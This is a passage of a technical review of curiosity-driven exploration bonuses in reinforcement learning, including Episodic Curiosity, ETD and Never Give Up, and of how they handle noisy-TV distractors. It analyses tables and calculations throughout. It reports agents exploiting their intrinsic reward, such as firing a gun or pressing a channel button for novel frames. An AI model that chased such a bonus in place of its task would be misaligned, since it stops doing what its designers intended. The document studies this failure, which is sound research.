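The 90th percentile is a compromise. In theory the maximum would be the right choice, since one nearby memory is enough to make an observation reachable, but the networks make mistakes, and a single false match among 200 memories would then cancel the bonus. With the 90th percentile and a full memory, about 20 entries have to be judged near before the score rises. So even with a perfect comparator, a new spot would keep earning a bonus until the memory held about 20 observations from around it.

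### Firing at nothing

Savinov and colleagues ran most of their tests in DeepMind Lab (DMLab), a simulator that can generate a 3D maze with a new layout and new wall textures for every episode. All the agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and differed mainly in their bonus.

One level had no task reward, and the researchers measured how much of the maze each agent covered. EC scored 475, and plain PPO, which has no novelty bonus, scored 191. ICM, the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues, scored only 72. Its coverage rose briefly early in training and then declined.

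The videos showed why. DMLab's standard action set includes firing a gun, and the ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Each shot changed the picture in a way that was hard to predict. The maze had no added television, and the actions had not been chosen to make ICM fail.

Removing the gun barely helped ICM, which then scored 87, against 217 for plain PPO and 492 for EC. The researchers suspect from the videos that the ICM agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where its view changes most from one step to the next.

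EC agents didn't develop the firing habit. This fits the intended argument, because the view after a shot is one step from the view before it. They also did better when there was a goal to find. In the "Very Sparse" level, the agent always starts in a different room from the goal. It earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal, then restarts somewhere else, and has 1,800 steps in total. Plain PPO averaged 8.6 points, ICM 11.2, EC 24.7 and ECO 40.5.

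A reference agent called Grid Oracle gets a bonus for every new cell of the floor it enters, computed from its true position, which the other agents never see. It averaged 54.3 points and a coverage of 796.

### How accurate does the comparator have to be?

The good results depend heavily on the comparator. When Savinov and colleagues replaced it with the dot product of the two embeddings, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, coverage fell from 475 to 48 and the score on "Very Sparse" from 24.7 to 5.8, both below plain PPO. When they left the embedding network at its random starting weights and trained only the comparator, coverage fell only to 392 and the score to 16.2.

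The full network labels about 93% of held-out pairs correctly, and the version with the simple formula about 78%. Raising the error rate from 7% to 22% was enough to turn a helpful bonus into a harmful one. Accuracy returned to 93% with the same formula once each of the two images had its own embedding network, so the formula itself didn't cause the drop.

Unfamiliar surroundings can do similar damage. An agent whose networks had trained on a single room instead of a maze covered only 43. Training the networks on 30 levels at once raised this to 348. None of these tests included a television, but if a distractor confuses the comparator about as badly as these changes did, the bonus will fail too.

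### The television tests

The paper's appendix reports tests with the random screens described earlier. One shows noise that the agent doesn't control, and the others show animal pictures or noise that change only when the agent presses a button (a special action). The screen is part of the agent's own display, so the agent can't walk away from it and can only stop pressing the button.

These are the scores on "Very Sparse", as means and standard deviations over 30 runs:

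| Screen | PPO | ICM | EC | ECO | Grid Oracle | ECO ÷ Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 2.2 | 40.5 ± 1.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| Noise, no button | 8.7 ± 1.9 | 6.0 ± 1.3 | 13.4 ± 0.6 | 26.0 ± 1.6 | 35.5 ± 0.6 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| 3 pictures, button | 6.5 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 13.8 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 1.3 | 35.4 ± 0.6 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| 10 pictures, button | 8.3 ± 1.8 | 4.7 ± 0.9 | 10.2 ± 0.8 | 17.8 ± 0.8 | 35.9 ± 0.6 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
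| 30 pictures, button | 6.3 ± 1.8 | 4.9 ± 0.7 | 7.4 ± 0.5 | 16.8 ± 1.4 | 36.3 ± 0.7 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |
| Noise, button | 6.1 ± 1.8 | 5.7 ± 1.4 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 35.4 ± 0.8 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |

And these are the scores on the easier level "Sparse", where the agent sometimes starts in the same room as the goal:

| Screen | PPO | ICM | EC | ECO | Grid Oracle | ECO ÷ Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
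| None | 27.0 ± 5.1 | 23.8 ± 2.8 | 26.2 ± 1.9 | 41.6 ± 1.7 | 56.7 ± 1.3 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |
| Noise, no button | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 7.7 ± 1.1 | 18.7 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 2.4 | 38.8 ± 0.8 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
| 3 pictures, button | 11.5 ± 2.1 | 10.0 ± 1.2 | 19.8 ± 0.7 | 24.3 ± 2.1 | 37.7 ± 0.7 | 0.64 ± 0.06 |
| 10 pictures, button | 10.9 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 1.2 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 26.6 ± 2.8 | 37.1 ± 0.7 | 0.72 ± 0.08 |
| 30 pictures, button | 8.5 ± 1.5 | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 0.6 | 37.4 ± 0.7 | 0.49 ± 0.02 |
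| Noise, button | 9.8 ± 1.5 | 7.6 ± 1.1 | 14.8 ± 0.4 | 18.9 ± 1.9 | 39.3 ± 0.8 | 0.48 ± 0.05 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's published averages and does not appear in the paper. Its ± combines the two standard deviations as if they were independent.

A screen can hurt an agent by spoiling its bonus, or by making the maze harder to see and the policy harder to learn. The ratio helps separate these effects. Grid Oracle sees the same screen as the other agents, but its bonus depends only on position, so the screen can't spoil it. Its score still falls by about a third, and by nearly the same amount for every kind of screen. Dividing another agent's score by the oracle's roughly removes this common loss, assuming the screen obstructs both agents in the same proportion.

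Measuring novelty in steps works when the screen shows noise and the agent has no button to control it. ECO's ratio is then 0.73 on both levels, practically the same as with no screen.

The ratio falls when there is a button. On "Very Sparse" it drops with every increase in the number of pictures and is lowest for endless noise, at less than half its original value. The trend is less regular on "Sparse", where the ratio is higher with 10 pictures than with 3, though that difference is within the spread of the runs. The clear drop comes between 10 and 30 pictures.

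ECO still beats plain PPO and ICM in every row, so these agents don't just press the button forever. Savinov and colleagues call their method reasonably robust to all the sources of randomness, which is fair compared with ICM. But ECO's score falls most with the screen closest to the thought experiment's television, the one with a remote control and endless new images. On "Very Sparse", that screen also removes most of the benefit of online training, reducing ECO's lead over EC from the usual 16 points to about one.

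In the work covered here, another group has repeated only the easier test, in which the agent has no button to control the noise. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024), a paper about training agents on synthetic experience, reran that test for half as many steps and added RND to the comparison. On "Very Sparse", ECO scored 12.9, plain PPO 4.1, RND 4.0 and ICM 2.8. As in the original, ECO scored far higher than the other methods.

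### Why would a button matter?

One possible explanation starts from the labels, but it is an inference from the scores above. The tables don't include direct evidence for or against it, such as how often the agents pressed the button.

The reachability network learns from the time that passed between two observations, which can be much longer than the shortest path between them. Suppose an agent stands still and presses the channel button 100 times. A single press could, by chance, switch from the first frame to the last or back again, but the training procedure labels the two frames as far apart because 100 steps passed between them.

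Several papers draw the same distinction for other reasons. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) point out that the network of Savinov and colleagues measures the steps of a random policy. The network also ignores direction, so it can't learn that an intact vase can become a broken one but not the reverse. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) says a key consideration is whether a learned distance reflects the agent's current policy or the best possible one.

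Elapsed time can't be the whole explanation. An agent that stands still in front of uncontrolled noise also produces frames from one spot that are labeled "far", yet that noise did not reduce ECO's performance relative to the oracle. The network's difficulty with images it has never seen can't fully explain the result either. Every frame of uncontrolled noise is new to the network, whereas an online network would have seen the three animal pictures repeatedly, yet the pictures did more harm.

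A picture controlled by a button stays on the screen between presses, and this may matter. If the agent presses the button at one step in ten and the patterns never repeat, two frames three steps apart show the same pattern about 73% of the time (0.9³), while two frames 50 steps apart show the same pattern about 0.5% of the time. A shared pattern is therefore strong evidence that two frames are close in time, so training a network to guess elapsed time encourages it to use that evidence. Noise that changes at every step contains no such clue, so training doesn't encourage the network to use the screen.

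This would also explain why more pictures do more harm. With three pictures, frames from opposite ends of an episode still match about a third of the time, so a match is weak evidence that two frames are close in time. With 10 pictures they match a tenth of the time, with 30 a thirtieth, and with endless noise practically never. A match therefore becomes a stronger clue as the variety of images grows, and the ratios on "Very Sparse" fall in the same order.

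With such a network, pressing the button makes the new frame look further from the stored frames than it is, because its pattern matches none of them. If the set of pictures is small, the agent soon has every picture in memory, but because the bonus uses the 90th percentile, it falls only when about a tenth of the memories look near. If the agent stays in one spot and the network relies on the picture alone, about a third of the memories match with three pictures, a tenth with 10, and only a thirtieth with 30. Thirty pictures would then inflate the bonus nearly as much as endless noise, and on "Sparse" the ratios for the two are almost equal.

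The basic version, EC, fits the explanation less well. Its ratio to the oracle on "Very Sparse" is 0.45 with no screen, 0.38 with uncontrolled noise, and 0.39, 0.28 and 0.20 with 3, 10 and 30 pictures. Noise with a button gives 0.32, which is higher than with 10 or 30 pictures, although the explanation predicts that it should be the worst. Perhaps recognising one of 30 animals is easier for an image network than matching two patches of static, but this is a guess. A simple, direct test would be to show the comparator two frames from the same spot, before and after a press, and check whether it still rates them as near.

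### Learning the distance itself

The comparator only predicts, with some degree of confidence, whether two observations are within k steps of each other. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, show the drawback in a small spiral maze. After training on 100 walks of 50 steps, the comparator distinguished a spot's immediate neighbours from everything else, but it scored most other places as equally far away. Their method, ETD, learns a distance instead.

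Let H be the number of steps until the agent, following its current policy, first gets from observation x to observation y. ETD uses the distance

d(x, y) = −log E[γ^H]

where E is the average over everything that might happen. If the trip always takes the same number of steps, this is just H × log(1/γ), and with γ = 0.99 each step adds about 0.01. The bonus is the smallest distance from any observation in the episode's memory to the current one. When Jiang and colleagues replaced this minimum with a percentile or an average of the nearest memories, the agent did worse.

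ETD learns the distance by contrastive learning, which means training a network to tell real pairs from random ones. In a real pair, y came some steps after x in the same episode. In a random pair, the two have nothing to do with each other. The network computes a score

f(x, y) = c(y) − d(x, y)

and learns to give real pairs the higher scores. The term c(y) depends only on y and absorbs how common that observation is, so what remains is the distance. No labels or cut-off at k steps are necessary. It is still a distance under the agent's own behaviour, however. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning can recover that distance but not the shortest one.

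Jiang and colleagues write that temporal distance mitigates the noisy-TV problem. A short calculation with their formula makes this look doubtful. Suppose the agent stands still and presses the button at every step, and each press shows any given picture with probability p. Then

E[γ^H] = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The formula measures how long a particular picture takes to turn up, so the distance to it grows with the number of pictures. With γ = 0.99, that distance is equivalent to a walk of 3.0 steps for three pictures, 9.6 steps for 10, and 26 steps for 30. In the intended argument, the distance was one step, because one press could bring up any picture.

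Endless noise produces absurdly large distances. The 10 by 10 patch of random pixels described earlier has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so p is about 10⁻³⁰ and the distance equals a walk of more than 6,400 steps. An agent that knew the exact distances would rate a new pattern of static as more novel than the far end of any maze it could cross in an episode.

So if ETD resists noise, it must be because the network fails to learn the exact distance. There is good reason to expect this when the agent doesn't control the noise. Up to a constant, the best possible score f(x, y) is the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y), which compares how likely y is after x with how likely it is in general. Fresh noise is equally likely in both cases, so its probability cancels and the score depends only on the agent's real situation. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument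 in words. Noise drawn afresh at every step doesn't help the network tell real pairs from random ones, so it doesn't affect the bonus.

The cancellation fails if a pattern stays on the screen between button presses. Two frames with the same pattern are then almost certainly a real pair, so the network benefits from using the screen's contents, just as the comparator would. On this reasoning, ETD should handle uncontrolled noise well but perform poorly when the agent can change the pattern with a button.

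The published test covers only noise that the agent doesn't control. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to every observation in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys and doors, so that no two observations were identical. NovelD, which gives a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode, failed completely, as one would expect of an exact count. Two methods that compare embeddings still worked reasonably well, and ETD did best. That is a real improvement over counting, but Episodic Curiosity had already handled this kind of noise in 2018.

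### Slow places and new places

Mohamed and colleagues propose C-TeC, which keeps contrastive learning but drops the memory. One network embeds the current observation and action, another embeds an observation from later in the same episode, and the bonus is the distance between the two embeddings. The bonus is high when the current observation and action give little information about where the agent will be later.

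Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC on a 256-by-256 grid with a region of random colours, and the agent still covered the whole grid. This test, too, had noise but no button for the agent to switch channels. In exploration without any task reward, C-TeC did much better than ETD in Crafter, a survival game, while ETD did better in a robot arm task. On two mazes, C-TeC matched ETD or did somewhat better.

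Their most useful result about distractors comes from a toy example. The agent chooses once between two branches with the same layout. On the left it moves down one level per step. On the right it gets stuck, with only a 10% chance of moving on at each step. An agent that maximised the ETD bonus chose the right branch, and one that maximised the C-TeC bonus chose the left.

Nothing on the right is newer or more interesting than on the left. It only takes longer to reach, and ETD measures novelty by how long things take. In a second example with similar delays, the ETD agent tried to stay at the deepest point of a tree, although it had been there many times in earlier episodes. A slow, random passage is therefore a distractor in its own right for this kind of bonus, even if every picture is perfectly clear. The arithmetic is the same as for the screen. A door that opens on one try in ten adds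 9.6 steps of distance, exactly as much as waiting for one of ten pictures. (The C-TeC agent had its own peculiarity in the second example, where it mostly stayed at a junction from which it could go several ways.)

One way out is to stop treating distance as novelty. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use the two for different jobs. Their agent picks goals from among the observations it has stored and then tries to reach them, and it scores each goal g by

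score = E[γ^H] × 1/n(g)

where H is the number of steps to the goal and n(g) is a visit count. The first factor is the quantity inside ETD's logarithm, except that the agent is now trying to get to g. ETD pays more when this factor is small, and SUN prefers goals for which it is large.

Yang and colleagues argue that the agent needs both factors. Their example has two separate rooms, and the agent usually starts in the first. If it chose goals by visit count alone, it would pick one in the second room, where it has rarely been, even when it can't get there. If it chose by reachability alone, it would pick the place where it already is. Using the product of the two, it picks the least visited place it can reach.

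In theory, this also stops the television from holding the agent's attention. A particular pattern of static is new, but the agent has almost no chance of making it appear again, so its score is close to zero. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, the first factor is about 10⁻²⁸, compared with 0.37 for a place 100 steps away. With 30 pictures, the first factor is 0.77, but the counts rise quickly and the score falls.

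In practice both factors are estimates, and one may treat two observations as the same goal while the other treats them as different. SUN's count for an observation is the number of stored observations within a fixed radius of it, after rescaling each feature. If the features include the screen's pixels, two patterns of static may be much farther apart than that radius, and each will have a count of 1. The network that estimates reachability may well ignore the static and rate every such frame as close by. The product would then be high for every frame of noise. The grid worlds Yang and colleagues designed for their tests include one-way passages, traps and tiles that move the agent at random, so the randomness affects where the agent goes, not what appears on a screen.

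## How does Never Give Up separate what the agent controls from noise?

Never Give Up (NGU), an agent from the AI company DeepMind, goes back to comparing embeddings instead of measuring novelty in steps, but it trains the embedding on a task that doesn't require information about anything the agent can't influence. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why this matters with a busy city, where pedestrians and vehicles keep changing the view. An agent rewarded for different views could collect a large bonus there without doing anything.

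The name Never Give Up (NGU) refers to another aim, which is to keep the agent exploring throughout training. A pseudo-count bonus fades over training, and once it is gone, the agent has no reason to return to a place, even if there is more to learn beyond it. NGU's bonus resets every episode, so the agent can again be rewarded for visiting places it reached in earlier episodes.

### How NGU computes its bonus

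Never Give Up (NGU) gets its embedding from an inverse dynamics model like the one in ICM, which is trained to infer each action from the observations before and after it. A passing car doesn't help predict the action, so training doesn't push the network to encode it. NGU only measures distances between embeddings, whereas ICM also predicts the next embedding.

The agent stores these embeddings in a memory that is empty at the start of each episode and gains one entry per step. On Atari, the longest episodes last about 27,000 steps and the memory has room for 30,000 entries, so it can hold a whole episode.

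To find out how new the current observation is, the agent looks up the k nearest embeddings in the memory and adds up their similarities to the current one:

episodic bonus = 1/(√(ΣK) + c), where K = ε/(d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance to a neighbour, d_m² is a running average of the squared distances to the nearest neighbours, and c and ε are small constants. The similarity K is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 for a distant neighbour. The sum of similarities acts as a visit count for the current episode, so the formula is a version of the usual 1/√n. The running average is necessary because distances between embeddings may differ greatly between games.

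Finally, NGU multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor for lifelong novelty:

bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

α = 1 + (RND error − average error)/(standard deviation of the error)

An observation gets a multiplier of 1 if RND's predictor makes an average or below-average error on it. So a place the agent has visited thousands of times can still earn the full episodic bonus if it is new in the current episode.

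If noise gets into the embedding, the agent can get about as large a bonus for it in the last episode of training as in the first, because NGU wipes its memory after each episode and the multiplier never falls below 1. With pseudo-counts, the count for a noisy screen could rise over a million frames until the bonus was almost zero.

### What near and distant neighbours pay

A calculation with k = 10 and both small constants set to 0.001, as in the paper's main text, shows how strict the kernel is.

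If all ten neighbours are at the typical distance, then d² = d_m² and each similarity is 0.001/1.001, or about 0.001. Their sum is about 0.01, its square root is about 0.1, and the bonus is 1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 9.9. If one of the ten is an exact match instead, the sum rises to about 1.009 and the bonus drops to about 1.0, so a single earlier visit removes about nine tenths of the bonus. With ten exact matches, the bonus is 1/(√10 + 0.001), or about 0.32.

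(The paper isn't consistent about ε. Its tables of settings list 0.0001 for Atari and 0.01 for the maze experiment described below. With those values, ten neighbours at the typical distance would pay about 31 and 3.2 respectively, while ten exact matches would still pay 0.32.)

The kernel is close to an exact count, because K falls to one half when a neighbour is only about 3% of the typical distance away. The full algorithm is a little more tolerant. It divides each squared distance by the running average, subtracts 0.008 and sets negative results to zero, so any neighbour within about 9% of the typical distance counts as an exact match. The table gives the bonus, calculated from the formula, when all ten neighbours are equally far away.

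| Distance to all ten neighbours, as a share of the typical distance | Bonus without the subtraction | Bonus with the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The embedding has to remove nearly all the noise. If two frames from the same spot are still 30% of the typical distance apart, the agent receives a reward of 2.9 per step for standing still, nine times the minimum.

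A fuller memory may not help much either. If the remaining noise scatters embeddings evenly across 32 dimensions (the size that worked best in Montezuma's Revenge), storing a hundred times as many entries brings the nearest ones only about 13% closer. NGU's memory is also sparse at the start of every episode, and Hou and colleagues observe that similarity-based episodic bonuses tend to be high for random states early on, while the memory is sparse.

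### A maze with flickering walls

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the embedding in a grid world they call the Random Disco Maze. Each episode uses a new 21-by-21 maze, and the agent sees all of it. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and stepping into a wall ends the episode. At every step, each piece of wall randomly takes one of five colours, so the agent practically never sees the same picture twice. There is no task reward, and success is the share of positions the agent visits.

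With the trained embedding, the agent learned to explore mazes it had never seen. Its strategy resembled depth-first search. It followed a branch as far as possible and then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to reach an unexplored part.

The researchers compared this agent with one whose embedding network kept its random starting weights, and with one using RND. Both comparison agents learned to avoid the walls, because dying would have cut off their bonus. Neither learned to explore, because moving back and forth between two cells already gave them a new picture at every step.

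The agent with the random embedding used the same kernel and the same kind of memory, also wiped after each episode. The resistance to noise must therefore come from the trained embedding, and the episodic memory provides no protection by itself. This fits the arithmetic above, because a random network mixes one moving agent with all the changing wall colours, so two frames from the same cell can be about as far apart as frames from different cells. The agent then receives roughly the bonus for the typical distance at every step.

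However, the maze is a favourable test because its wall colours change whatever the agent does. The agent's change in position is enough to identify its action, so the network can ignore the colours. Noise that the agent's own actions trigger would help identify those actions, so the network could learn to encode it. ICM showed this problem when the agent could press a button to change the channel on a television in the maze.

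### Information that the embedding keeps or loses

Training the network to predict actions doesn't force it to discard everything irrelevant to that task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues checked what their embedding contained in Montezuma's Revenge by training a linear model to predict facts about the game from it.

The linear model recovered the player's position to within about 12 units, less than 10% of the range. This is unsurprising, because the change in position reveals the action. The model also identified the player's room with an error rate slightly above 20%, compared with 96% for guessing. Predicting the action doesn't require knowing the room, but the extra information is useful here because it lets the agent tell rooms apart. Noise that isn't needed to predict the action, such as a flickering screen, could be retained in the same way.

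The embedding can also lose important information. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can use each key on the nearest door for a small reward or save it for a door further on. The number of keys it holds greatly affects what it can reach, but is of little help in predicting whether its last action was "left" or "jump".

To see what a better embedding would achieve, the researchers replaced the learned one with facts read from the game's memory: position, room, level and number of keys. The single-policy agent's average score rose from 8,700 to almost 15,000. When they wiped the agent's memory only after every third episode, the agent with the hand-made facts chose a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes, scoring about 14,700 in the first and 34,000 in the third. The agent with the learned embedding did not vary its choices this way, presumably because the number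 of keys had too little effect on the distances between embedded states.

### Raw images in the lifelong multiplier

RND doesn't use the embedding. Its input is the raw image, so the noise that the embedding removes still reaches the multiplier.

The multiplier can only enlarge a bonus that already exists. Suppose the agent stands in front of a television, the embedding ignores the screen, and the memory contains ten exact matches. Even at the maximum multiplier of 5, the agent receives 5 × 0.32 = 1.6 per step, while it would receive 9.9 for reaching a place that is new in this episode, without any increase from RND. Noise in the raw image therefore shouldn't be enough to keep the agent at the screen.

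The multiplier also can't stay at 5 for long, because it compares each error with the average. Suppose the RND error has one high value at the television and one low value everywhere else, and the agent spends a share p of its time at the television. Once the averages have caught up, the multiplier there is

α = 1 + √((1 − p)/p)

The multiplier drops below 5 once p exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. It is 2 if the agent spends half its time at the television and 1.33 if it spends 90% of its time there.

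The greater danger is that noise can hide real discoveries. Suppose the agent that spends half its time at the television enters a new room whose RND error is halfway between the low and high values. That error equals the average, so the room gets a multiplier of 1, the same as a corridor the agent has crossed throughout training. If every image contains noise, the errors may differ mainly by chance, and the multiplier is then a poor measure of lifelong novelty.

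The Atari results show that the multiplier can either help or hurt. Here are the average scores and their reported spread over three runs of 35 billion frames each:

| Agent | Pitfall! | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, without RND | 15,200 ± 9,400 | 3,000 ± 0 |
| One policy, with RND | 9,400 ± 2,200 | 8,700 ± 1,200 |
| 32 policies, without RND | 7,700 ± 900 | 3,000 ± 0 |
| 32 policies, with RND | 8,400 ± 4,500 | 10,400 ± 1,600 |

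In Montezuma's Revenge, RND roughly tripled the score. In Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features, the single-policy agent scored higher without RND. But scores varied enormously across the runs without RND, and the difference disappeared in the agent with 32 policies. RND also slowed the 32-policy agent's learning in Pitfall!, which is perhaps better evidence of harm than the final scores.

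Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues offer three hypotheses about Pitfall!. First, many of its rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for discovering another one. Second, RND agents tend to keep interacting with danger, and Pitfall! has plenty of it. Third, the on-screen timer keeps changing, so the agent can see many more different images without leaving a room.

The timer's readings recur in every episode and aren't random, but each can appear with any room and any player position, so RND receives far more distinct images than the game has distinct situations. The timer is of little use to the inverse dynamics model for predicting actions, because time passes whatever the agent does. The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper includes no test of it, such as covering up the timer.

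Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of noise more directly in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*. They attached a patch of white noise to every frame of Montezuma's Revenge and ran NGU's bonus on a newer agent called MEME, whose performance deteriorated significantly. They attribute this to RND, which becomes useless under such noise and leaves the agent with only the exploration it can do within one episode.

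Saade and colleagues also tested their own bonus, RECODE, which uses the same kind of embedding but no RND, and the result supports their explanation. RECODE keeps one memory throughout training, in which it groups similar embeddings into clusters and counts the visits to each cluster. An embedding far from all existing clusters starts a new one only with a small probability (5% on Atari), so a single odd frame rarely gets its own cluster. With the noise added, RECODE's average score stayed about the same, though the runs varied more. The embedding had evidently removed enough of the noise for counting to work, which suggests that RND was the component that failed.

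When Saade and colleagues gave RND the embedding instead of the raw image, the agent could not solve Pitfall! or Montezuma's Revenge. The embedding keeps changing while it trains, so a familiar place can produce an unfamiliar vector, which RND rewards as if the place were new. An embedding trained beforehand seemed to work better, but the agent can't adapt it to what it finds later. NGU's episodic memory largely avoids the problem of a changing embedding because it lasts only one episode, which leaves the embedding little time to change.

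### Can standing still begin to look new?

The running average d_m² may be a second weak point. This is an inference from the published algorithm, and none of the experiments tests it directly.

NGU measures distances relative to the average distance of recent nearest neighbours. While the agent explores, that average reflects the spacing between places, and a little noise left in the embedding is small by comparison. If the agent stands still, its nearest neighbours are other frames from the same spot, and only noise separates them. The average shrinks, so the same noise becomes larger relative to it.

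Suppose the squared distance between neighbours is 1 while the agent explores and 0.005 while it stands still. At first, subtracting 0.008 removes the noise completely. It no longer removes all of it when the average falls below 0.005/0.008 = 0.625, which happens once the agent has stood still for about 38% of the steps in the average. The table shows how the bonuses change. The new place in the last column is at a squared distance of 1 from its neighbours.

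| Share of steps spent standing still | Bonus for standing still | Bonus for a new place |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 14 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 30 |
| 99% | 5.7 | 76 |

The bonus for standing still eventually rises to more than half the initial bonus for a new place. But the smaller average also raises the bonus for new places, so moving on remains far more attractive, though its advantage falls from a factor of 31 to 13. By the earlier television comparison, with γ = 0.99 and steady bonuses, a factor of 13 still justifies walking about 250 steps without a bonus.

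The rescaling would do more harm in two other situations. If an agent has never found its way out, it hasn't experienced the larger bonus outside, and the growing bonus for doing nothing may keep it from looking. If there is also a task reward, the bonus for noise could come to outweigh it, because the task reward doesn't grow as the average shrinks.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a similar effect for bonuses normalised by the statistics of the current batch. This normalisation magnifies small differences, so the reward persists even as real diversity declines.

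How quickly this could happen in NGU depends on how quickly the average discounts old values. An average over all of training would barely change after one idle episode. *DEIR* (Wan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt NGU's bonus on a simpler learning algorithm and used a moving average that keeps 99.7% of its old value at each update. With that setting, a motionless agent would reach the 90% row of the table after about 770 updates.

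Wan and colleagues added random noise to every value in the agent's view in MiniGrid, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of the value's range. ICM, RND, NGU and NovelD lost nearly all of their reward in three quarters of the noisy tasks, whereas their own method, DEIR, never lost more than a quarter of its reward. The rescaling, RND, or an embedding that didn't remove the noise could each have contributed to NGU's failure. The reconstruction of NGU also differs from the original agent, which learned from far more data.

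Other results suggest that the rescaling is not always harmful. RECODE also divides by a moving average of distances, which adapts faster than NGU's, and it coped with the noisy version of Montezuma's Revenge. E3B, another episodic method with an inverse dynamics embedding, also worked reasonably well in the noisy MiniGrid test by Jiang and colleagues. They think its embedding still measured distances between states imperfectly, which would be consistent with some noise getting into the embedding.

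### One network, 32 policies

A bonus that never fades causes a problem even without a distractor, because the agent keeps exploring when it should be collecting task reward. In Pong, where the first side to reach 21 points wins, NGU with a single policy lost by an average of 9.4 points, while its base algorithm, R2D2, won by 21. The intrinsic reward seems to have outweighed the task reward, since an NGU agent trained without any task reward did about as badly, losing by 8.4.

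The full version of NGU therefore learns a family of 32 policies, which differ in the weight β they give to the bonus. One network represents them all and takes the choice of β as an input. The weights are

β₀ = 0, β₃₁ = 0.3, and βᵢ = 0.3 × σ(10 × (2i − 30)/30) for those in between

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This puts most policies near one end or the other. Twelve have a weight below 0.03, thirteen have one above 0.27, and only seven lie between. The policy with β = 0 also looks furthest ahead, with a discount factor of 0.997, while the most exploratory policy uses 0.99.

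During training, 256 copies of the game run in parallel, each with a fixed β. For the reported scores, the agent uses β = 0, so it no longer pursues the bonus. In Pong, the agent won by 19.6 points with this setting, while the same network lost by 9.7 points with β = 0.3.

Two policies were enough for Pong, but not for exploration. In Pitfall!, families of 2 and 8 policies scored slightly below zero, a family of 16 scored 5,000 and a family of 32 scored 8,400. Each policy learned only from its own experience in these runs, so the β = 0 policy apparently benefited from exploration through the weights it shares with the others. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also let the policies learn from each other's experience, average results on the hard exploration games became slightly worse.

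In Montezuma's Revenge the ranking reversed, with the most exploratory policy scoring 16,800 and the β = 0 policy 10,400. To score more than about 16,000, the agent has to give up easy rewards along the way to the second level, which the β = 0 policy failed to learn to do.

Sharing one network also has limits. In Ice Hockey, NGU lost by 4 goals on average, while R2D2 with the same learning rule won by 85. The researchers suspect that exploring and winning require almost opposite behaviour in such games, which makes it hard for one network to represent both.

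The family of policies doesn't make the bonus more resistant to noise. If the exploratory policies got stuck watching a television, the β = 0 policy would get no bonus for watching it, but it would have little useful exploration to learn from.

### Effects that take longer to appear

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that, in some environments, an action's effects may take more than two consecutive steps to appear. A model that compares only two neighbouring observations can miss such effects, and the embedding is then not trained to keep them. For example, if an agent presses a switch and a door opens ten steps later, the model may not link the door's opening to the agent's action.

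The inverse model can fail even when every action has an immediate effect. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives an example with six states in a ring, where one action moves the agent forwards and the other moves it back. Suppose the embedding gives the same vector to states 1 and 4, to states 2 and 5, and to states 3 and 6. The agent then appears to move around a ring of three states. Each pair of consecutive vectors still shows the direction of movement, so the inverse model predicts every action perfectly and there is no error for training to correct.

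With such an embedding, an NGU agent that started in state 1 and took three steps forwards would find an exact match in its memory. Its bonus would fall from about 9.9 to about 1.0, even though it had never visited that state before. This is the opposite of the noisy-TV problem, because something new looks familiar. The training task that filters out the noise also causes this error.

A natural remedy is to predict actions from observations that are several steps apart. With enough steps, this provably recovers the part of the world the agent controls, under conditions such as a finite number of states and deterministic movement. But *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that this method can still fail, and adds a requirement that the next embedding be predictable from the current one and the action. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) notes that, without this requirement, no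 finite number of steps is enough if the controlled part of the world moves in a regular cycle.

Saade and colleagues point out that a network can often predict a single action from small local details, such as how one object shifts, without learning where the agent is. They therefore train their embedding, CASM, on sequences with some of the observations and actions hidden, so that the network has to use the wider context.

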